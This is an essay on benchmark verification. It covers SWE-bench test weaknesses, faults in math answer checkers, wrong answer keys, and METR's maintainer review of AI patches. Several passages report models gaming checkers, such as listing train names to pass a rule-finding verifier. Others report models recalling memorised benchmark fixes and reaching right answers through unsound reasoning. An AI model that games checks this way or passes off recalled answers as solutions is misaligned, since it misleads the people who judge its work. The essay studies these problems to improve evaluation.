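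One of the 22 concerned `Point2D`, which creates a point in SymPy. With a certain option off, SymPy rejected ordinary numbers as imaginary coordinates. The submitted patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever the option was off, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Extrapolating from their sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three systems' scores by about six percentage points.

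SWE-ABS uses a more aggressive method, in which a language model writes tests for code that the human fix affects but the existing tests never run. The model also writes deliberately wrong versions of the fix and, if one passes, adds a test to reject it. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes.

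Li and colleagues also began with wrong versions of the fix, some written by a language model and others made by simple edits such as replacing a condition with "false". For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one of these versions passed all the original tests. They used the versions that passed to generate new tests, and discarded 23% of the candidate tests because they seemed to depend on incidental features of the human fix. That left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The scores of the ten leading systems fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

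Li and colleagues' main example is django-11276, a task from the web framework Django. The function `escape()` replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes, and the task is to change the format of its output. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links. It has to reverse the replacement before it processes an address, so it depends on the format. The human fix changes both functions. A patch from the coding system Trae changes only `escape()`, so `urlize()` is still written for the old format. The original test checks that `escape()` produces the new format, so both patches pass. Li and colleagues' test sends an address through both functions and checks the resulting link. The human fix passes this test, but Trae's patch fails.

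Few people would want the links in their pages to break, even if the issue they filed was only about `escape()`. The original test expects the right result, but it misses the problem because its author tested only the function that the issue named.

The five systems in this table appear in both SWE-ABS and the study by Li and colleagues. The numbers are the percentages of Verified tasks that each system resolved.

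| Coding system | Original tests | UTBoost | Li and colleagues | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

Trae scores higher than live-SWE-agent on the original tests and on two of the stronger suites, but lower on the third. A company choosing between them would get a different answer depending on who wrote the tests.

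### When a different patch is a wrong patch

Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 22 were wrong and 4 were correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct, even though they had the issue, the project, the human fix and tests that showed exactly how each patch differed from that fix.

In matplotlib-25311, for example, a user can't save a figure to a file because the figure contains a link to the window that displays it, and Python can't save the window. The submitted patch discards the link on saving and leaves it empty on loading, which is a common way to handle this. The human fix keeps the link available after loading. The issue is a request only for saving to work, and nothing in it indicates whether the link should still be there after loading.

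More tests would not help here. A test author could add one that requires the link, and the submitted patch would then fail, but only because the author had decided something the task left open.

Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix, while the estimate for incorrect patches was 11%. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share that was "behaviorally incorrect," which confuses a different patch with a wrong one.

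The new tests may themselves be too strict because they use the human fix as the standard. The SWE-ABS team inspected its results and found tests that depended on peculiarities of the human fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. It corrected those tests before reporting the 20% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. The task django-10973 is to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five submitted patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number, as when someone types 12345 into a settings file without quotation marks. SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong. A careful developer would probably want to prevent this failure, but the issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and a developer could reasonably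 say that passwords belong in quotation marks.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training models. The audit was designed to depend less on opinions of this kind. The auditors were language models, and they could call a test too strict only if they wrote an alternative fix and showed that the test rejected it. This requirement eliminates imagined faults, but the auditor still has to judge whether the alternative is a good fix, because running the test shows only that the test rejects it.

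Even so, some errors are clear. Li and colleagues read 66 of the patches that their tests had rejected and judged them invalid, with at most one ambiguous case. But these were the researchers' own judgments, and a project's maintainers might judge its patches differently.

### A pass that depended on a name

Models sometimes pass tests that nobody could satisfy from the description alone. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, asks for a way to let people edit existing records through a web form without adding new ones. The tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, but the description doesn't give that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1, then used the name and passed the tests.

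The pass does show something about the code, since an option with the right name but no working code would have failed. But if another model wrote an equally good option and called it `no_new_records`, that version would fail even though it gave users the same feature. If the original contributor had chosen that name instead, the verdicts would be reversed with no change to either program. The two verdicts therefore differ only because one name matches the contributor's, and GPT-5.2 could match it without being told the name because it had seen the contributor's work.

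The problem affected models from three companies. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and for some tasks each of them reproduced the human fix or details of the task description from memory. For one task, Claude reproduced a code comment word for word.

Thirty-one tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of a score on Verified. The best reported score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI describes only one of the 31 tasks in detail, and memory may not explain them all, but it could explain a difference as large as those six months of apparent progress.

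Memory also undermines the earlier claim that an imperfect verifier can still rank models correctly. That claim requires the same error rates for every model, but an overly strict test rejects good work from a model that hasn't seen the project's later history and accepts it from one that has. Two equally capable models could therefore get different scores because one remembers more of Django's release notes.

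### How much of the benchmark survives

A defender of the outcome view can reply that these are faults in particular tests. OpenAI reported no fault in about 84% of the tasks in Verified and about 70% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. *TestJack* (2026), an audit that counts a pass as refuted only when a confirmed test shows the work to be faulty, refuted 61 of 805 passes on Verified, or 7.6%. A defender can add that nobody could call a test faulty unless there were a fact about which programs work.

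The last point is correct for tasks like pylint-4551 and django-11276, where it is a fact whether the diagrams show the types or the links work. It doesn't apply to the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify. Those programs do differ, but whether the difference is important is a matter of judgment.

The survival rates are also real evidence. If passes recorded only the test authors' preferences, independent auditors would not find that the great majority of passing patches still work on new inputs. However, whether a patch survives an audit depends partly on how hard the auditors looked. On Verified, UTBoost found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and SWE-ABS later found a weakness in 251. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost's method, with a newer model, on the same ten systems they had tested with their own. The two methods rejected 129 and 329 patches, with only 14 in common,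 so neither can have found everything. If all the rejections are right, 444 of about 3,850 passing patches are wrong, or 11.5%, and a third method would probably find more.

Verified is also a favorable case, because dozens of developers had already screened it. On SWE-Bench Pro, *TestJack* refuted 219 of 751 passes (29.2%). It refuted even larger shares on two benchmarks with purpose-built verifiers, 43.5% on DeepSWE and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, so the weakness is evidently not confined to tests borrowed from pull requests.

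Attempts to repair the faulty tasks have had mixed results. SWE-Bench Pro V2 kept 642 of the 731 tasks after its builders repaired some and discarded others. The other corrected edition revised 102 of the 119 tasks that users complained about, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. The SWE-Gym auditors had less success. They usually left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the description, then checked that the addition didn't give away the solution and that the task now passed the audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions, and the auditors removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

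Adding a sentence such as "call the new parameter `edit_only`" to the instructions makes the task fair. A model no longer needs to have read the release notes, and a failure now means that it ignored an instruction or wrote code that doesn't work. The fix also partly supports the encoded-judgment view, because the author chose the name and the added sentence just tells the model what it is. Weak tests need a different fix, which is to add more tests. Whether that could ever remove the author's judgment from a suite is a separate question.

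It matters whether the faults are random or systematic, and they look systematic. A few habits account for most of them. Contributors write tests for their own change and tend to try little beyond the case in the bug report. Li and colleagues classified the gaps in a sample of 77 tasks and found that 56% came from trying too few kinds of input and another 20% from testing only some of the paths through the code that the fix had changed. In 17%, the test checked too little about the result, and in 8% it did not account for the environment in which the program would run.

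The errors also repeat, like the false positives that Zhang found on MBPP. All 25 patches that omitted the password conversion passed the original test, and any future patch with the same omission will pass it too. Choosing harder tasks doesn't help. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, although the second benchmark is much harder for models. A benchmark ten times as large, built from pull requests in the same way, would give a more precise score with much the same errors.

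## Whether a matching final answer shows that a problem was solved

Mathematics problems with definite answers are the best case for the outcome view. Their answers don't depend on anyone's choices, as parameter names in a software project do, so they avoid many of the disputes that arise over SWE-bench. But an answer checker shows only that the end of a response matches a stored answer. To conclude that the model solved the problem, we have to assume that the checker can match equal answers written differently, that the model's reasoning supports its answer, and that the stored answer is right. Auditors have found many exceptions to each assumption.

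### Equal answers that fail to match

Xin tested four answer checkers without needing anyone to judge which answers were right. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that couldn't change their value, such as adding a period at the end, so any rejection was a false negative. Xin also made changes that altered the value, such as adding 1, and counted any acceptance as a false positive. The audit used 43 kinds of change and 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin had invented to cover rare notations, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

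| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation, then fractions and decimals |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Could not read the answer |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation |

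The bottom two rows differ only in the settings of Math-Verify, a program from Hugging Face. The default setting is LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use. With that setting, the program accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under this setting, although an earlier report on answer checking had attributed failures to the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. The two settings gave opposite results on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a model's score can depend on a setting that, according to Xin, researchers almost never report.

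The cascade failed for a different reason. It crashed or stopped without a verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, though it never rejected one it could parse. An answer that crashes the checker usually gets no more credit than a wrong one.

These percentages are not error rates for real responses, because models may rarely write a period after a boxed answer. They also don't all cover the same rewrites, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle. That left 31,266 rewrites for two of the checkers and 22,953 for another. Xin acknowledges that deciding what a checker claims to handle took judgment, and published those decisions so that others could contest them. Without the invented answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

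The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical stage compares a response a with a reference b and accepts if |a − b|/|b| is at most 10⁻⁴. If the reference is 10,000, a response of 10,001 passes because the relative difference is exactly 10⁻⁴. If the reference is 1,000, a response of 1,001 fails because the relative difference is 10⁻³. With a reference of one million, the rule would accept any answer within 100 of it. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all of those with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate was therefore 16.0%, but the rate for each individual problem was either 0% or 100%.

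A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded quantities, such as 3.1416 for π. But if a problem asks how many ways some guests can be seated and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong. The cascade applied the same relative tolerance to both kinds of problem. On AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, this flaw would go unnoticed, and the other three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one.

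### How often checkers reject right answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small DeepSeek reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. Two language models then reexamined 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had rejected, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

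Over 38% of the answers the checker rejected were false negatives, though the paper's abstract gives that figure as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave over a million responses, so false negatives made up less than 9% of them. If nearly all the accepted answers were right, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi report a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

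Correct answers were most often rejected because the response or the reference contained ordinary language. The next most common cause was formatting, followed by notation, such as when one answer was an interval and the other an inequality. In one problem collection, drawn from Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found slightly more errors. They used 8,000 responses to problems from four training collections. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and two people who reviewed 200 of its judgments almost always agreed. When any of three rule-based checkers passed an answer from a strong DeepSeek model, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But rule-based checkers recognized only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as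 78% on a harder collection. The checkers also did worse with stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers.

A match is therefore very good evidence that a response agrees with the key, and a mismatch is weaker evidence that it doesn't. A benchmark of hard problems could understate progress as a result, since the models that solve the most problems also write the most answers that a checker can't read. Gupta and Joshi note that test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs.

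Builders can reduce these errors by asking for answers in a form that leaves less to interpretation. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, requires each model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer as a number or an algebraic object, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Builders can also have a language model reconsider the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, although such a grader is no longer a verifier in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues found that this improved recognition of right answers, but that empty characters or garbled text could fool many of the models they tried as graders.

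Most of these errors fit the measurement view. Since 0.5 equals 1/2, a checker that rejects one when the key is the other has measured the response incorrectly. But even a checker that recognized every equality would sometimes give the wrong verdict, because an expression can equal the answer without solving the problem. Suppose the problem is to factor x² − 1 and the key is (x − 1)(x + 1). The MATH checker described in the first section takes the difference between the response and the key, and accepts the response if the difference simplifies to zero. It would therefore accept x² − 1, which only repeats the question.

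Unreduced fractions raise the same difficulty. The fraction 12/36 equals 1/3, and someone who wants a probability will accept either, but a teacher who asked for lowest terms will accept only 1/3. Xin counted rejecting an unreduced fraction as a failure for two of the checkers, but not for the other two, which don't claim to handle such fractions. Even when two expressions are mathematically equal, the author still decides whether to accept both.

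### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 36/64 into 3/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the first fraction to illustrate one of six ways in which a language model reached right answers by unsound reasoning. The team's baseline was a small model from the Qwen family, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. Its most common fault, found 34 times, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 times, it jumped to the right result with no valid derivation, a fault the team calls a Miracle Step.

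One of the model's responses contains several of these faults. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfy a certain equation for every n. The left side is the sum of two numbers, one obtained by starting at n and applying f a total of g(n) + 1 times, the other by starting at n and applying g a total of f(n) times. The right side is f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1. The only solution is f(n) = n with g(n) = 1. The model first guessed two other pairs, which failed at n = 1. It then proposed the right pair without saying where it came from, checked it only at n = 1, and concluded that it worked for every n. Its argument that there were no other solutions confused f(f(n)) with n².

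The response passes because its final answer matches the key. But the problem is to find all such pairs, and most of the difficulty lies in proving that there are no others, which the response doesn't do. Checking only the final answer gives this response the same score as a complete proof.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes recalled answers from its training data, so they made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems where the model had used a Miracle Step and 63% of those where its reasoning had other faults. This shows that the model often had access to the right answer before it wrote any reasoning, though it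 doesn't prove that the model had memorized the answers.

Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning, though less often. Mang and colleagues gave them 32 questions and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the team had chosen questions on which all of the small model's right answers rested on unsound reasoning.

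*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides a better estimate. Thirteen judges, who had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 problems. For 112 of these problems, which came from a benchmark that normally grades only final answers, the judges graded only proofs with correct final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which suggests that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

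The difference between the two models is a problem for anyone who ranks them by final answers. If two models scored 80% on final answers and lost accuracy in these proportions, one would score about 74% and the other about 57% on a benchmark that required proofs.

Letting a model make many attempts also inflates its score, because it will eventually reach some right answers for bad reasons, and one matching answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the small model that Mang and colleagues studied produced at least one sound solution to 26.7% of the problems. Counting any matching answer raised its score by 31.2 points.

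### Why few benchmarks grade the reasoning

After a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed in 2023 that labeling each step of a solution could produce better reward models than labeling only final answers. But grading steps is harder than comparing answers, because graders have to agree on what counts as an error.

Reviewers don't always agree. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people review right answers step by step and let them disregard minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. Mang and colleagues counted such errors. Their example is a solution that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for |x|. This solution could be a true positive under the first set of rules but would be a false positive under the second. Dekoninck and colleagues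 had to write guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain, and revised them after a trial with about 300 proofs.

The other obstacle is that checking proofs in ordinary language takes so much work that it is difficult to evaluate AI systems this way at scale, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains. (Proofs written for a proof checker avoid that work but raise other questions.) Language models could do the grading, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged proofs about as accurately as their human judges. But *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model graders on university mathematics, found the models too lenient. In one case, proofs left out a necessary assumption that a graph was connected. A human expert gave them half marks, but the models didn't penalize the omission enough. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried cheaper models as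 graders, found that they were either inaccurate or biased toward certain models' work, and built its benchmark from problems with final answers instead.

### The right labels without the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles whose answer was itself supposed to be a piece of reasoning. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car."

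The checker applies the model's rule to the trains and compares the resulting directions with the labels. The answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes because it gives the right direction for both trains, but it doesn't contain a rule. Some models just listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5 once presented its list as a rule under which a train is eastbound if it contains any of several cars identified by name.

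To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left properties such as color unchanged, and tested the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names doesn't. The researchers gave each model 250 puzzles at the hardest level, running GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort. Adding the answers that failed after renaming to those that survived it gives the score that the original checker would have awarded:

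| Model | Passes the original check | Still passes after renaming | Answers that pass only the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68% | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 77% | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 |

On the original check, GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models, scores highest and the largest scores lowest. After renaming, the order reverses. Nano had found a valid rule for about 3% of the puzzles, but someone who saw only the original scores would think it was the best model in the table.

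Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because models trained without it never used them. In their training experiment, rewarding only the right labels produced shortcuts, and rewarding answers that stayed correct after renaming prevented them. However, two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 across all difficulty levels. The study also covers only one kind of puzzle.

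The renaming check doesn't guarantee a good rule either. A model could describe each eastbound train by its colors and other properties instead of its name. This answer would pass as long as no westbound train fit any of the descriptions. But it might be no better than a list of names at predicting a new train's direction. The model is told to give a minimal rule, but neither check tests whether the rule is minimal.

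### Who wanted the answer, and for what

The instructions for the train puzzles ask for a rule, so a list of directions that passes is a false positive under those instructions. Someone who only needed the directions of those trains could reasonably accept it as a complete answer. Most mathematics problems are less explicit about whether the reasoning matters, so whether a matching answer is enough depends on what the person who set the problem wanted.

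An engineer who needs the value of an integral will be satisfied with the right number, however the model found it. A teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method, so a student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes has failed. Mathematicians usually want the argument more than the answer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* describes final answers without a complete proof as "of limited value to the mathematical community." Some mathematicians want more than a correct argument. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a project in which referees graded AI solutions to ten hard problems as they would journal papers, and could ask for revisions because of inadequate citations even if the mathematics was right.

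The engineer's case is the most favorable to the outcome view, but it differs from a benchmark. People run a benchmark to predict how a model will do on problems that have no key, not to learn answers the key already contains. A method that happens to work on 16/64 is poor evidence about other fractions, and a remembered answer is no evidence about a problem the model has never seen. For this purpose, many right answers with unsound reasoning are false positives, even if the person reading the score cares only about answers.

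A defender of the outcome view can fairly object to treating every faulty explanation as a failure, because the written reasoning may not be how the model found its answer. Mang and colleagues showed that a model often has access to the right answer before it writes any steps. If it found that answer by a reliable internal process and then explained it badly, marking it down would underestimate its ability. New problems partly test this, because a model that relies on memory should do much worse on them, while one that only explains itself badly should not. But a high score on new problems still isn't enough for someone who needs to check a model's answer to an unsolved problem, since the explanation may be all they can check.

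### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys can be unreliable even when experts write and vet the problems. Expert mathematicians did both for FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers went through the benchmark, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in total.

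That figure includes both problems with faulty wording and problems with wrong answers, and Epoch AI doesn't say how many there were of each. The distinction matters because a wrong answer is a mistake in mathematics, whereas the answer to a badly worded problem may be correct for a different question from the one written.

One of the public problems had the second kind of fault. According to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had given 281,718,171,540, which was the right answer to the problem as worded. But the wording was wrong, and the key held the answer to the problem its author had meant to ask. Epoch AI corrected the wording. If it had changed the key instead, those models would have passed. Mathematics determines the answer to each version but not which version the author should have asked. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified faced a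 similar choice when a description and its tests disagreed.

Another public example contained a formula that made no sense. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote the problem confirmed the error and thanked the reader who had pointed it out. The reader believed nobody else had reported it, although this was the first FrontierMath example problem to be made public.

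References also contain errors outside very hard mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises, were wrong. They also report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. So grading the reasoning doesn't eliminate wrong references, because people can misjudge the steps too.

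Wrong keys support the outcome view in one respect, because a key can be wrong only if there is a correct answer, and mathematicians can usually establish what it is. Someone who finds an error can show the author the calculation, and the author has to accept it or find a mistake in it. By contrast, the researchers who couldn't classify 51 SWE-bench patches had no calculation to settle the question.

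But the fact doesn't affect the verdict until somebody changes the key, as with a key that lists 92 for 7 × 13. Until then, the verdict depends on what the author believed, as the encoded-judgment view holds. For the FrontierMath problems with wrong keys, this lasted until June 2026.

Wrong keys also change the meaning of a very high score. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 90%. To score 95%, a model has to match the wrong key on at least half of those problems, either because it makes the same mistakes as the author or because it has seen the key. A pass on one of those problems is therefore evidence of a mistake or of exposure to the key, much as passing the test for `edit_only` was evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered Django's history.

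These errors are more difficult to find in harder problems. Few people can check an answer that took a specialist days to work out, and those who can may have little reason to repeat the work. A strong model can help, as it did in Epoch AI's review, because a well-argued disagreement with the key gives a person somewhere to start looking. That person then has to decide whether the model or the author is wrong, because the checker simply marks any answer that differs from the key as wrong.

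## Whether people who inspect the work agree with the verdict

If a pass meant that the work had achieved the intended outcome, the people who wanted that outcome should accept the work. For a patch to an open-source project, those people include the maintainers, who decide whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

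### What the maintainers accepted

Four active maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude) and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which METR picked at random. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from, but it acknowledges that they may have recognized a model's style or a fix from their own project's history.

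The projects had merged all 47 human patches long before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them on review. METR treated 68% as the best score that such strict maintainers would give and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points below scores based on the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it. Both figures cover all the tasks the models attempted, and METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

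METR's best-known finding, that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, has a smaller denominator because it excludes patches that failed the tests. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 passing patches. (The other 31 of the 296 appear to be failed patches from a separate check.) Suppose, using round numbers close to METR's averages, that a model passes the tests on 56 of 100 tasks and maintainers would merge 21 of those 56 patches. The unadjusted gap is 35 points. The adjustment divides 21 by 0.68, which gives about 31, so the adjusted gap is 25 points. Those 25 patches are 45% of the 56 that passed, or roughly half. Without the adjustment, maintainers would reject 35 of the 56, or 63%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), a news report on the study, gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

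The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the projects' standards or the individual reviewers'.

METR also estimated how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress in AI to close even a tenfold gap quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. That would require acceptance by maintainers to improve along with test scores. METR found that acceptance was improving 9.6 points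 a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included.

### Broken fixes and unwelcome ones

The reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons have different implications for the tests. If a patch doesn't fix the bug, the tests missed what they were written to detect, and the pass is a false positive by anyone's standard. The same is true if the patch breaks other code, which regression tests are supposed to catch. But if the code works and is merely verbose or ignores the project's conventions, the tests didn't measure anything wrongly, because they weren't written to check style.

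METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no overall percentages in its text. The Decoder quotes METR as calling failures of core function "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches didn't work properly. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude 4 Opus, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this respect than Anthropic's models. Two models with similar test scores could therefore leave maintainers with different amounts of work.

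METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, estimates how much work a patch can still need after it passes its tests. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects and graded its patches with tests from the original human fixes. The model passed 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged that none could be merged unchanged. Eleven of the 15 had already failed the tests, so only the other four help show whether passing is enough. One of those four had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

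One patch added a function that cuts up text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. It passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. However, it came without proper tests or documentation, and it didn't use a counting function that the project already had. METR thought fixing these problems would take 15 minutes, but someone who only wanted to cut up text could have used the function immediately.

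The two studies aren't directly comparable, because METR told the maintainers in March to ignore missing tests. It also removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the reviewers that the patches had passed an automated grader, both of which probably helped the models. But the models had one attempt and no chance to revise, which put them at a disadvantage to human contributors, who normally respond to comments before a maintainer merges their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the usual automated checks were unavailable. The results come from three projects, one benchmark and one way of running the models.

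### Patches that the tests rejected

METR tested its assumption that maintainers would reject any patch the tests rejected. Reviewers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found tests that could reject good work in more than half of its tasks, but OpenAI had picked tasks that its own model kept failing, and unfair tests would be more common among those. METR didn't select its patches at random either, but took them from a pilot and a later check.

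The two groups also answered different questions. OpenAI's auditors asked whether a test could reject some valid fix, while METR's reviewers judged the particular patch that had failed. If a test only passes patches that use an arbitrary function name, a patch that uses another name and also leaves the bug in place will fail, and a maintainer will agree that it should. A maintainer may also reject a working patch for its style, and the review then won't show that the test was unfair. With only 27 issues, one case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, even in a random sample.

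Maintainers seem to treat passing tests as close to a requirement. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub and found that most of the merged ones had failed few or none of their automated checks. Maintainers can see the results before they decide, so their decisions don't independently confirm that the checks were right.

### Reviewers who reject merged code

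The 68% baseline makes it hard to treat review as the real outcome. Maintainers had already accepted all 47 human patches, but METR's reviewers rejected about a third of them, so competent people disagreed about the same code. Some of the disagreement may have good explanations, such as conventions that have changed since the original merge, but whether a patch fixes a bug doesn't depend on whether a second reviewer likes it.

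The reviewers also rated how far each patch had come toward being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. So the reviewers mostly agreed that the human patches were nearly ready, and much of the disagreement was over whether that was enough to accept them. METR also tried a lower threshold, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and a reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so strictness about final details can't explain the whole gap between the test results and the reviewers' decisions.

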